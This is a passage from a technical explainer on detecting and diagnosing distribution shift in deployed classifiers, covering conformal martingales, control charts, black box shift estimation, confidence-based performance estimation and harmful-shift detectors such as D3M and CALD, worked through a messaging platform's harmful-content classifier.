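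On corrupted images, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the standard martingale, averaging 7.3 against 25.4 for handwritten digits and 12.2 against 34.3 for mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. It missed slightly more real changes in both cases (2.9 against 2.4, and 6.6 against 5.9). On the most severely corrupted photographs, it missed fewer changes and detected them faster, with an average delay of 130 images instead of 170.

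WATCH also reduces the problem of shrinking capital. It averages the capital of five versions of the betting strategy described above, each with a different rate of redistribution. One version redistributes all its capital equally before every input, so its bets cancel out and its capital stays at 1. The average therefore never falls below 0.2.

The false-alarm guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. Earlier versions of the paper omitted a necessary condition, which the researchers found after using the language model Claude Opus 5 to review their proofs. Under this condition, each new observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. In their three-observation counterexample, a bettor can expect to gain 8.3% on a bet that should be fair. The covariate shifts in their experiments satisfy the condition. However, once WATCH starts adapting, it compares every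 new case with the same reference set, so the p-values are no longer independent. The guarantee is then exact only if the reference set is large enough to match the true distribution of scores, or if the team draws a new reference set for every case. The weights can also be wrong. In one simulation, WATCH raised an alarm when a simple classifier could not separate old inputs from new ones, but it handled the same shift well with a neural network.

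The main limitation for the messaging platform is that the weighted martingale needs true labels, because it is computed from the model's errors. Without labels, the platform can use only the input-only martingale, which cannot distinguish messages about a football tournament from a dangerous new kind of message. The platform could run the full method on the messages in its labelled audits, but the detection delay would then be measured in audited messages, not all messages.

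### What correlated inputs do to charts and martingales

Both methods can become very unreliable if successive inputs are correlated. On the platform, an argument between two users produces a run of similar messages, and a spam campaign can last several days. Bourazas gives an example for a CUSUM with an unchanged run length of 200. If each day's deviation from the baseline is half the previous day's plus new random variation, the run length falls to 38, because high days tend to follow high days and the running sum climbs without any lasting change. If high days tend to follow low ones, the run length increases to 743, but real changes take longer to detect.

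The standard remedy is to predict each day's value from the previous days and chart the prediction errors, which are approximately independent. This restores the false-alarm rate but makes lasting changes harder to detect, because the predictions soon include part of the change. In the same example, a lasting rise of one standard deviation shifts the prediction errors by only about 0.58 of their own standard deviation. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would take about 28 days to detect this shift, instead of 10.

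Correlation breaks the assumption behind Ville's guarantee for conformal martingales. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that forecast the next 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values. They simulated 60 streams in which nothing changed and set the threshold so that at most 5% should ever cross it. Two or three of the 60 streams crossed it when the targets were independent, and 58 or 59 did when the targets overlapped. Feeding a martingale a seven-day average every day can create the same problem, since consecutive averages share six days.

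Han and colleagues found similar failures with real data on electricity, traffic and weather, where the martingale crossed the threshold in all 180 runs. Freezing the forecasting model did not prevent these failures, so using a fixed classifier does not prevent them either. Betting on only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee in the simulation when the scores came from the true model. On the real data, it reduced the share of runs that crossed the threshold from about 65% to 3% or 4%. Part of this reduction may come from having far fewer forecasts to bet on.

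The platform could likewise include only one message per conversation, or shuffle each day's messages before betting on them. Shuffling removes patterns within the day but not differences between days, so weekends and ordinary daily variation in the flag rate would still look like changes. A chart can allow for this variation with wider limits, but a martingale that bets on individual messages has no equivalent setting. The team could have it bet on daily flag rates instead, ranking whole days against each other. With the betting strategy above, an alarm at 100 would then take at least 12 days, however large the change.

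A control chart is therefore the better default for the platform's daily flag rate, because the team expects to monitor indefinitely, can measure how much normal days vary, and can investigate an occasional false alarm. Martingales are more suitable when inputs arrive one at a time and are close to independent, the normal distribution is unknown, and a false alarm would be disruptive, for example because it automatically takes a model out of service. They work best over a limited period, such as the first weeks after a launch, before the capital has shrunk much.

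## Finding what changed and estimating the new true rate

Suppose the platform's flag rate doubles from 2% to 4%. The classifier now flags about 80 messages a day instead of 40, and any of the three control charts would almost certainly raise an alarm on the first day. The alarm does not identify which messages changed or how many of them are harmful. The team can investigate in this order, with the cheapest checks first:

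1. Run the replay set, in case the classifier itself has changed.
2. Check the volume of messages and the data pipeline.
3. Split the flag rate by source and group.
4. Read the messages most typical of the new data.
5. Label a sample of flagged messages.

### Volume, pipeline and groups

The flag rate is the number of flags divided by the number of messages, so the team should check both numbers. Suppose the classifier normally flags 40 of 2,000 messages a day, or 2%. If a new filter removes 1,000 harmless short greetings a day before they reach the classifier, the flag rate rises to 4%, though nobody writes anything different. If an update instead makes the app resend every message that the platform blocks, there are 80 flags in 2,040 messages, which is also about 4%. The team can look for such faults by counting empty, duplicated and cut-off messages and by listing the software released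 around the day the rise began.

If the pipeline is working, the team can split the flags by language, country, account age and app version. In the earlier example, the classifier flags 3.8% of Portuguese messages and 1.8% of the rest. Even if every message were now in Portuguese, the overall rate would be only 3.8%, so a change in the mix of languages cannot by itself explain 4%, and the rate must have risen within at least one language. If all 40 extra flags fall on the 200 Portuguese messages, their flag rate has gone from 3.8% to about 24%, and the translation model is an obvious thing to check. With dozens of groups, a few will look unusual by chance, so the Bonferroni correction applies here too.

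### Finding the most typical new messages

The changed messages may not belong to any group that the platform records. To help find them, the team can read the messages that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently labels as new. In all their experiments, Rabanser and colleagues found such examples useful for describing the change. They also looked for the inputs whose removal would most increase a test's p-value, but the results were unremarkable.

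This is how they found that the sixes in MNIST's training and test sets differ. Many of the top-ranked images were sixes, so they compared the average six in each set. A separate test on the sixes alone then gave a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion.

On the platform, a classifier trained on all messages might mostly learn to recognize this week's harmless gossip. Training it only on flagged messages would be better, using the 1,120 from the four-week reference period and the 560 or so from the first week after the rise. The team should also read the messages ranked as most typical of the old data, in case a kind of message has disappeared. The top-ranked messages are extreme cases, so the harmful share among them is not an estimate of the harmful share in the whole stream.

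### Black box shift estimation

To estimate how many messages are now harmful, the team has to correct the flag rate for the classifier's errors. Lipton and colleagues call their method for this *black box shift estimation*, because it uses only the classifier's outputs. Write y for the true class and ŷ for the classifier's output, with p for the reference data and q for the new data. Then for each output i,

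q(ŷ = i) = Σ p(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j), summed over the true classes j

The left side is the share of new inputs that receive output i, which the team can count. The probabilities p(ŷ = i | y = j) form the classifier's *confusion matrix*, which the team can estimate from labelled reference data. Only the new class shares q(y = j) are unknown. There are as many equations as classes, so the team can solve for these shares by inverting the matrix.

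For the platform, the equations are

0.04 = 0.90π + 0.01(1 − π)

0.96 = 0.10π + 0.99(1 − π)

The second adds nothing, because both pairs of shares must add up to 1. The first gives

π = (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) ≈ 0.0337

The true rate has tripled from 1.12% to 3.37%, although the flag rate has only doubled. Wrong flags account for about one percentage point of the flag rate both before and after the rise, so correct flags have grown from one point to three. There are now about 67 harmful messages a day, and the classifier misses about seven of them.

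The method makes three assumptions. First, the change must be a label shift, so that a fixed classifier keeps the same error rates within each class and the old confusion matrix still applies. Second, every class in the new data must also appear in the reference data. Third, the confusion matrix must be invertible, meaning that no class's pattern of outputs is a linear combination of the other classes' patterns, but the classifier does not have to be accurate.

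Epidemiologists have long used the two-class version to correct surveys for the errors of a medical test. They usually call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, though Buck and Gart had published a precursor to Lipton and colleagues' method in 1966. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to language models that grade other models' answers.

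### When the correction breaks down

The correction divides by the share of harmful messages the classifier catches minus the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. For the platform this difference is 0.89, which is also the determinant of the confusion matrix. If it were zero, the matrix would be singular. The classifier would flag harmful and harmless messages at the same rate, so the flag rate would not depend on the true rate.

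A nearly singular matrix is almost as bad. Suppose a classifier flags 12% of harmful messages and 10% of harmless ones. With 2,000 messages, chance alone moves its flag rate by about 0.67 percentage points. Dividing by 0.02, the difference between the two rates, gives an error of about 34 points in the estimated true rate. For any number of classes, Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error that is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix and measures how close the matrix is to being singular.

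If a classifier with several classes gives the same outputs for two of them, such as fraud and spam, the team can estimate their combined share but not the share of each. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes, or averaging the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its decisions, which can help if a rare class never gets the highest probability. They also recommend labelling equal numbers of examples from each class if possible, because otherwise a rare class has too few.

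The error rates are estimates too. With r for the flag rate, s for the share of harmful messages caught and f for the share of harmless ones wrongly flagged, Rogan and Gladen's variance for the corrected rate is

[ r(1 − r)/n + π² s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of new messages, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless messages in the labelled test. If the platform's launch test used 200 harmful messages and 2,000 harmless ones, one day's estimate of 3.37% has a standard error of 0.55 points. With only 200 harmless messages, it would be 0.91 points. Collecting more new messages would reduce only the first term.

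The false positive rate matters most when positives are rare, because almost every message is then harmless. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with HIV tests. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowers this estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 uninfected people.

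Poor estimates of the error rates can also make the corrected rate negative, which is impossible for a true rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a language model to check recommended titles against a catalogue. For one catalogue, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The estimate of specificity (the share of negatives that a classifier correctly leaves unflagged) came from three labels. On the platform, a flag rate that stayed clearly below 1% would also give a negative estimate of the true rate. The team could then conclude that the false positive rate had fallen or that the launch test had overestimated it.

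Outdated error rates can be more dangerous because the corrected estimate may look precise. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used language models to judge two other models' answers to biology questions, and corrected both scores with the same error rates. With one judge, the corrected difference in accuracy was −33 points (95% interval −49 to −19), but the true difference was +5 points. The judge was much worse at assessing one model's answers than the other's, so the shared error rates did not fit both. A platform that applies its launch-test error rates to a new kind of message runs the same risk.

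*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language-model judge that caught about a fifth of the failure patterns in a system for customer transactions. It concludes that when such a judge reports no failures, nobody can put any limit on the true rate without human labels. This holds if the judge misses some kinds of failure entirely. But if it catches a fifth of every kind, zero flags in 2,000 cases would put the true rate below about 0.75% with 95% confidence.

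### Three explanations for the same flag rate

The estimate of 3.37% depends on label shift. Suppose instead that the harmful messages have not changed at all, but the football tournament has made harmless messages look more suspicious. The true rate is still 1.12%, and the false positive rate f must satisfy

0.04 = 0.90 × 0.0112 + f × 0.9888

so f has risen from 1% to 3.0%.

A third possibility is that flagged and unflagged messages are each as likely to be harmful as before. About 51% of flagged messages were harmful, as were 0.11% of unflagged ones. If this still holds, the true rate is 0.04 × 0.51 + 0.96 × 0.0011, or about 2.1%. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) calls this assumption a *stable calibration curve*. It resembles covariate shift but is stricter, because covariate shift allows the mix of messages with the same score to change, which can change the share of them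 that are harmful.

Labelling 100 flagged messages separates the three explanations:

| What stayed the same | New true rate | Harmful among 100 flagged messages |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's error rates within each class (label shift) | 3.37% | 76 |
| The probability that a flagged or unflagged message is harmful | 2.1% | 51 |
| The harmful messages and their number | 1.12% | 25 |

The standard error of each count is four or five messages, so chance is unlikely to confuse neighbouring rows. Moderators already review flagged messages, so these labels take little extra work. To distinguish only between the top and bottom rows, the team could bet on each label as it arrives, as with a test martingale. A harmful message is three times as likely under label shift, so it triples the capital, while a harmless one cuts it to about a third. If the change is label shift, the capital typically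 passes 100 after about ten labels. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) develops this kind of test for cases where labels are scarce and arrive one at a time, and a candidate correction already exists.

Flagged messages can't show how many harmful messages the classifier misses. If the classifier now caught only 45% of harmful messages and the true rate had risen to 6.7%, the flag rate would still be about 4%, and about 76 of 100 flagged messages would still be harmful. Ruling this out requires labels for unflagged messages as well.

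The choice of assumption matters less when the classifier is better. Wu and Resnick simulated data sets with known true rates, then estimated those rates under the right and the wrong assumption. With a weak classifier, wrongly assuming label shift gave an estimate of 98% when the true rate was 33%, and wrongly assuming a stable calibration curve gave 24% when the true rate was 60%. With a strong classifier, the same two mistakes gave estimates of 63% and 53% when the true rate was about 60% in both cases.

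Wu and Resnick also estimated the share of toxic comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube for each week of 2022. The choice of assumption affected the estimates far more than sampling error did. Towards the end of the year, Twitter/X was estimated to be less toxic than Reddit under label shift, but more toxic under a stable calibration curve. Wu and Resnick think the stable curve fits toxicity better, because the words cause readers to judge a comment toxic. Fraud is closer to label shift, since the intention to defraud comes before the text. A platform whose "harmful" category includes both toxicity and fraud may not fit either assumption well.

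### Testing the label-shift assumption

Flag counts alone cannot test for label shift, because any flag rate between 1% and 90% is consistent with some true rate. Scores provide more information. If only the class shares have changed, the new score distribution must be a mixture of the old distributions for harmful and harmless messages. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, turn this into a test:

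1. Find the mixture of the two old distributions that comes closest to the new one, and record the remaining gap, for example with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic.
2. Simulate many data sets of the same size in which label shift holds, using the estimated true rate.
3. Compute the smallest gap for each. The p-value is the share of simulated gaps at least as large as the real one. (The published algorithm has this inequality the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

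A small p-value is evidence against label shift, but a large one does not confirm it. Vaz and colleagues give a counterexample in which the new negatives have the same scores as the old positives. If football messages scored exactly like fraudulent ones, a mixture with more fraud would fit perfectly. The test would then accept a tripled true rate that did not exist, and only labels could reveal the mistake.

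Lipton and colleagues suggest a test that uses the messages' features instead. It weights each labelled reference message by the estimated factor by which its class's share has changed, which is 3 for harmful messages and about 0.98 for harmless ones. It then compares the weighted reference data with the new data using maximum mean discrepancy. Under label shift, the two should differ only by sampling error. This test could distinguish football from fraud even if their scores were identical, as long as their features differ.

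Wu and Resnick propose a check that estimates the true rate with two independent classifiers, first assuming label shift and then assuming a stable calibration curve. The assumption under which the two classifiers agree is more plausible. In May 2022, an unannounced change to Perspective API suddenly gave many comments much lower scores, which allowed an unplanned version of this check. Wu and Resnick fitted a separate calibration curve for each version of the API. The estimates that assumed stable curves hardly changed, while those that assumed label shift fell sharply.

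### Identifying the type of shift automatically

Roschewitz and colleagues combine several of these steps in an automatic procedure for medical images. It starts with their joint test of scores and features. If this finds a change, the procedure estimates the new share of each diagnosis, resamples the labelled reference images to match, and compares the features again. If the features no longer differ significantly, the procedure attributes the change to prevalence shift (their term for label shift) alone. If they still differ, there is a covariate shift, and the procedure checks whether prevalence has changed too. If the scores differed before the resampling but not after it, the procedure classifies the change as a mixed shift. Otherwise, it classifies the change as covariate shift only.

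They tested this with a reference set of 2,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 mammogram examinations or 1,000 retinal photographs. They created each shift by resampling real images, and repeated each experiment 200 times. The table gives the average share of shifts that the procedure both detected and identified correctly:

| Type of shift | New images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
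| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Mix of scanners or image sources | 500 (250 examinations for mammograms) | 89% |
| Prevalence and another shift together | 1,000 | 85% |

The identification rate varied the most for mixed shifts. The procedure identified all of them in retinal photographs but only 75% in one set of X-rays in which the proportion of women had also changed.

The procedure is biased towards attributing changes to prevalence, because it treats the lack of a significant difference after resampling as evidence that nothing else changed. A subtle covariate shift in a small batch can therefore be mistaken for a change in prevalence. This would be a particular problem on the messaging platform, where the extra flags come from only about 2% of the day's messages, too few for a test on all messages to detect reliably. Comparing only the flagged messages would make the change much easier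 to detect.

Roschewitz and colleagues also note that their procedure cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, because both count as covariate shift. To tell them apart, a hospital needs records of which machine took each image and who the patient was.

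## Judging whether the change harms the model

Many changes that a monitor detects do no harm. Let M be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and let p and q again be the old and new distributions of inputs. If the correct label for each input stays the same, the error rate goes from p(M) to q(M), so the change does harm only if q(M) is larger. A drift test can detect a shift in probability anywhere among the inputs, but only a shift into or out of M affects the error rate. Without labels, the team has to guess which inputs belong to M.

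Harm also depends on what the team measures. Here are the platform's two earlier examples, both of which raise the flag rate to 3%:

| | Flags that are correct | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed per day | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 51% | 90% | 2.2 | 98.9% |
| Football tournament | 34% | 90% | 2.2 | 97.9% |
| Fraud wave | 67% | 90% | 4.5 | 98.8% |

The tournament wastes the moderators' time but doesn't let more harmful messages through. The fraud wave makes flags more reliable but doubles the number of harmful messages the classifier misses. Accuracy is a poor measure of either effect, because a classifier that never flagged anything would also score 98.9% on a normal day.

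### Chest X-rays and the arrival of COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Ontario. A classifier scored each image for 14 findings. They repeatedly compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between the two periods, using maximum mean discrepancy on image features and classifier outputs together.

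This test detected both the start and the end of the first COVID-19 wave, each after a delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed, so by that measure the obvious change in the patients was harmless. AUROC is the probability that a random patient with a finding gets a higher score than a random patient without it.

The result is limited because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the score did not measure whether the classifier was useful for diagnosing it. AUROC measures only how the classifier ranks patients, so it can stay the same while a fixed threshold produces more false alarms. A language tool extracted the "true" labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such tools too. Averages can also hide harm. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the average scores moved by less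 than 3%, but the scores for some individual findings moved more.

The drift test also missed some changes. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected increases in inpatients or patients over 65 only when they reached 30%. With 500 images, it could not detect even a 50% increase in men. A drift test that detects nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing harmful has happened, especially in a small hospital that needs months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

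Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed experimentally that a change can be detected without harming the classifier. They applied 30 alterations, such as blur and added noise, to chest X-rays and monitored two public classifiers. Tests on internal features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and tests on the outputs in 52%. They then altered the features only in directions that the classifier's final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. The feature test still raised an alarm in all six of these cases.

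They also tried to predict the damage from the size of the drift. The change in the average predicted probability was the best predictor of a worse Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities), with less than half the error of always guessing the average damage. For the loss of AUROC, the same signal did 63% worse than guessing the average, and a feature-based signal did best. A team therefore has to choose its measure of harm before choosing a signal.

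### Estimating performance from confidence

A classifier's scores already contain an estimate of its errors. Scores are *calibrated* if, for example, 30% of the messages with a score of 0.3 are harmful. *Confidence-based performance estimation* adds up calibrated scores s to estimate each kind of result:

correct flags = Σ s, over flagged messages

wrong flags = Σ (1 − s), over flagged messages

missed harmful messages = Σ s, over unflagged messages

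On a normal day, the platform's 40 flagged messages would have an average calibrated score of about 0.51, so about 20 of them would be correctly flagged. The 1,960 unflagged messages would average about 0.00115, so about two of them would be harmful messages that the classifier missed. From these counts the team can estimate precision, recall (the share of harmful messages caught), or any other measure that depends on them.

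The estimate of plain accuracy is the average confidence, where confidence is the probability the classifier gives its predicted class. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that this estimate is unbiased if the scores are calibrated on the new data. In their simulations it often beat more complicated methods, but the best method depended heavily on the case. They point out that earlier studies evaluated such methods on thousands of inputs at a time, while a monitor often has only hundreds.

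The method's estimates can be wrong if the classifier's scores are not calibrated on the new data. If the extra flags during the football tournament have the same average score as the old ones, the method will still estimate that 51% of flags are correct, even though the true figure has fallen to 34%. Label shift causes the opposite error. If the share of harmful messages triples from 1.12% to 3.37%, a message with a score that used to correspond to a 50% chance of harm now has a 75% chance, so the method underestimates both correct flags and misses.

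Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, correct the calibration for covariate shift:

1. Train a classifier h to distinguish labelled old inputs from unlabelled new ones.
2. Give each old input the weight (n_old / n_new) × h(x) / (1 − h(x)), where h(x) is the estimated probability that the input is new.
3. Recalibrate the scores on the weighted old data.
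4. Apply the estimates above to the new data.

If the platform's old data include some labelled football messages, these now get more weight, and the recalibrated scores fall towards the true risk. In tests on more than 900 combinations of models and US census data, this method gave more accurate estimates than the others compared. It can fail under concept drift, or if the old data contain nothing like the new inputs.

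*Average thresholded confidence*, or ATC, does not need calibrated scores. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, choose a confidence threshold t on labelled old data so that

share of old inputs with confidence below t = error rate on old inputs

The estimated error rate on new data is the share of new inputs whose confidence falls below a threshold t, which is set using old data. Suppose an image classifier is wrong on 8% of 10,000 old images. The team sets t so that 800 of those images fall below it. If 1,500 of the next 10,000 images fall below t, the estimated error rate is 15%. The low-confidence images need not be the misclassified ones, as long as the number of low-confidence images rises and falls with the number of errors.

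The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for ATC and two alternatives. The first alternative estimates accuracy as the average confidence after calibration on old data. The second estimates the error rate as the share of inputs on which two separately trained models disagree.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two models | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
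| ImageNet, new collections of images | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, artificially corrupted | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon product reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Toxic online comments | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Unfamiliar subgroups within known classes (four data sets) | 22–30 | 21–30 | 7–18 |

ATC is clearly the most accurate here, but its errors are largest for the unfamiliar subgroups, where a team would most need a warning. Garg and colleagues also construct a simple case, with one reliable feature and one misleading one, where ATC overestimates accuracy if the inputs with the strongest reliable feature disappear from the stream. They prove that no method can work every time without assumptions about the shift.

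The platform's normal error rate is 1.1%, so an estimate that is typically off by one percentage point is too inaccurate to distinguish a good week from a bad one. The platform also needs separate estimates for harmful and harmless messages. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that estimates of sensitivity and precision on altered CIFAR-10 images were off by an average of 17 points with a single ATC threshold and 8.5 points with a separate threshold for each class.

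### Disagreement between models that agree on old data

Many models can fit the same training data equally well. They must give similar answers on inputs like the training data, but they can differ elsewhere. If it is easy to find a model that performs well on the old data but gives different answers from the classifier on the new data, the old data are not enough to establish which of the two is right on the new data.

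Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan introduced in 2023, fine-tunes copies of the classifier to disagree with the original on a new batch while keeping their accuracy on the training data. It raises an alarm if this produces much more disagreement than the same procedure does on held-out old data. The method requires access to the training data and a new round of fine-tuning for every batch.

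Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, replace the fine-tuning with random sampling. Their method, D3M, has three steps:

1. *Train.* Train the classifier with a last layer that produces a probability distribution over scores for each input, instead of fixed scores. The classifier's official prediction comes from the average over this distribution.
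2. *Calibrate.* Draw m held-out old inputs. Sample K alternative sets of predictions for them, and record the highest share that differs from the official predictions. Repeat this many times to learn what is normal.
3. *Deploy.* Compute the same number for m new inputs. At a 10% significance level, raise an alarm if it is at least as high as the 90th percentile of the recorded values.

With ȳ_i for the official prediction on input i and ŷ_i^(k) for the k-th alternative, the recorded number is

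φ = max over k of (number of inputs with ŷ_i^(k) ≠ ȳ_i) / m

D3M needs neither the training data nor further training after launch. However, a team cannot simply add it to an existing classifier, because the classifier must have the special last layer from the start.

Nguyen and colleagues tested it on three changes known to reduce accuracy: patients from different hospitals in a heart disease data set, a new collection of CIFAR-10 photographs, and tissue slides from another hospital. The table gives the share of batches on which each method raised an alarm at the 10% level.

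| Data set | Inputs per batch | Test on classifier outputs | Old-versus-new classifier | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 13% | 15% | 24% | 38% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 46% | 98% | 82% | 69% |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 7% | 3% | 37% | 40% |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 12% | 4% | 83% | 74% |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 16% | 11% | 97% | 89% |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 87% | 59% | 96% | 99% |

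D3M kept its false alarm rate on unchanged data below 10% on all three data sets. Its detection rates varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50 heart patients. They also depend on a temperature setting that controls how varied the sampled predictions are. If the temperature is too high, D3M can flag every batch, whether or not the data has changed.

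Since all three changes were harmful, these results do not show whether D3M ignores harmless ones. The researchers tested this on hospital records. A model trained on data from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days lost little or no accuracy in later half-years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they instead trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the stream, accuracy fell, and D3M and all the other methods detected the change.

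The theory behind D3M supports less than the paper suggests. The proof that increased disagreement between models implies reduced accuracy assumes that correct labels stay the same and that disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε). Here ε is the classifier's original error rate, and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the old and new distributions in the probability of any set of inputs. The inputs on which two given models disagree form such a set, so their disagreement cannot rise by more than κ, and the condition cannot hold for any real shift. An alarm is evidence that the old data no longer determine the answers, but the classifier's answers may still be right.

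The practical version of D3M is also closer to a confidence test than its name suggests. It draws each alternative prediction at random from the classifier's own temperature-adjusted probabilities. If the predicted class has an adjusted probability of 0.9, about one draw in ten will disagree with it. The expected disagreement is therefore one minus the average adjusted confidence, so D3M will tend to miss errors that the classifier makes confidently. Nguyen and colleagues also note that if the classifier is poorly trained, alternative models may already disagree with it as much on old data as on new data, and a harmful shift may then trigger an alarm hardly more often than chance.

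### Harmful shift in tabular foundation models

Foundation models for tables, such as TabPFN and TabICL, use labelled example rows supplied by the user to make predictions for new rows, without task-specific training. A team therefore has no task-specific classifier to retrain in several versions. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapts the disagreement approach to these models with a method called CALD.

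CALD briefly fine-tunes only the model's final component to predict a small set of labelled old rows correctly while contradicting the model's original predictions on the new batch. These two goals conflict less on shifted data than on familiar data, so the error on the labelled rows falls further. CALD repeats the procedure on known old data and raises an alarm if the error for the new batch is unusually low. With 50 such repetitions and a 5% significance level, the false-alarm rate on unchanged data is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. This guarantee does not cover the main results below, because the learning rate was chosen using data known to have shifted.

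Their benchmark is useful because it includes harmless changes. They classified a change as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, which gave seven harmful and seven harmless data sets. These are the average alarm rates over each group for batches of 128 rows:

| Method | Alarms on harmful changes | Alarms on harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
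| Probability of the predicted class | 95% | 55% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance (from old data, in feature space) | 65% | 39% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 94% | 83% |

MMD detects nearly every change, harmful or not. CALD with TabICL does better, but much of its advantage over a simple confidence test comes from one data set, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points and the confidence test always raised an alarm while CALD never did. Without that data set, CALD raises alarms on 50% of harmless batches and the confidence test on 48%.

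Some of these false alarms are debatable. CALD almost always raised an alarm on bank marketing data, where the model's accuracy fell by 4.4 points, just under the limit for "harmful", and many teams would want to know about that. But it also did so on hospital readmission data, where accuracy improved by 2.3 points. Nguyen and colleagues use the set M to explain that their statistic reacts to changes anywhere in the feature space, while harm depends only on the inputs the model gets wrong. They exclude pure label shift, concept drift and adversarial inputs from the method's scope.

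### A learned error estimator in a sequential test

If labels arrive promptly, a team can test for harm directly. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas calculates an upper confidence bound U for the average error on old data. For the new data it uses a *confidence sequence*, a lower bound L that stays below the true average error at all times with a chosen probability, however often the team checks. (It is related to the test martingales described earlier.) The method raises an alarm when

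L > U + tolerance

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of failing, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds for any type of shift, including concept drift, because the method measures the errors themselves.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the true errors with predicted ones. They train a second model on labelled data to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. Exact errors are hard to predict, so they only count inputs that probably have a large error. On further labelled data, they try many pairs of thresholds, one for true error and one for predicted error. They keep the pairs for which at most 20% of the inputs above the predicted-error threshold fail to exceed the true-error threshold, and choose the pair that finds the largest share of the large true errors. In production,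 a sequential test tracks the share of inputs above the chosen predicted-error threshold.

Suppose 10% of old inputs have a large error and the estimator finds 72% of them, so correct selections make up 7.2% of the stream. If 20% of all selections are mistakes, mistaken selections add another 1.8%, and the estimator selects 9% of the stream in total. The guarantee against false alarms requires that mistaken selections make up, on average, no larger a share of the new stream than of the old. Under that assumption, if the selected share rises to 20%, at least 18.2% of new inputs must have large errors, up from 10%, so the shift is harmful.

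By the same arithmetic, an imperfect estimator makes harmful changes harder to detect. The selected share has to exceed 10% + 1.8%, or 11.8%, to rule out a harmless explanation. If the estimator still finds 72% of large errors, their true share has to reach about 14% before an alarm is justified, even with unlimited data and no tolerance.

To test the selection step, Amoukou and colleagues removed certain groups from the training data of models for house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health, then gradually returned those groups to the stream. The error estimators were weak, explaining less than 30% of the variance in the errors, but the selection still found 40% to 90% of the large errors. Mistakes nearly always made up less than 25% of selections, though they sometimes reached 40%. The experiment somewhat favours the method, because the researchers describe removing the groups only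 from the main model's training data, so the error estimator could probably learn from labelled examples of them.

Such examples may be scarce. Badea and colleagues' error estimators for their two X-ray classifiers explained only 6% and 8% of the variance, too little to test the method fairly. The messaging platform would also have few examples of missed messages, because audits of unflagged messages rarely find them, so an estimator would mostly learn to recognize wrong flags.

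### What each method needs, and what happens when it is wrong

| Method | What the team keeps after launch | What it trains | Which errors it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | One threshold | Nothing | Confident ones |
| Confidence-based estimation with reweighting | Labelled old data | An old-versus-new classifier and a new calibration for each batch | Those on inputs unlike any in the old data |
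| Detectron | The full training data | Copies of the classifier for each batch | Those that the copies cannot avoid without losing accuracy on old data |
| D3M | The model and the normal disagreement rates | A special last layer, before launch | Confident ones |
| CALD | Labelled example rows and the normal losses | The final component, briefly, for each batch | Those from changes that barely alter the model's features |
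| Learned error estimator | The estimator, its thresholds and the bounds from old data | The estimator, before launch | Those unlike the errors in its labelled data |

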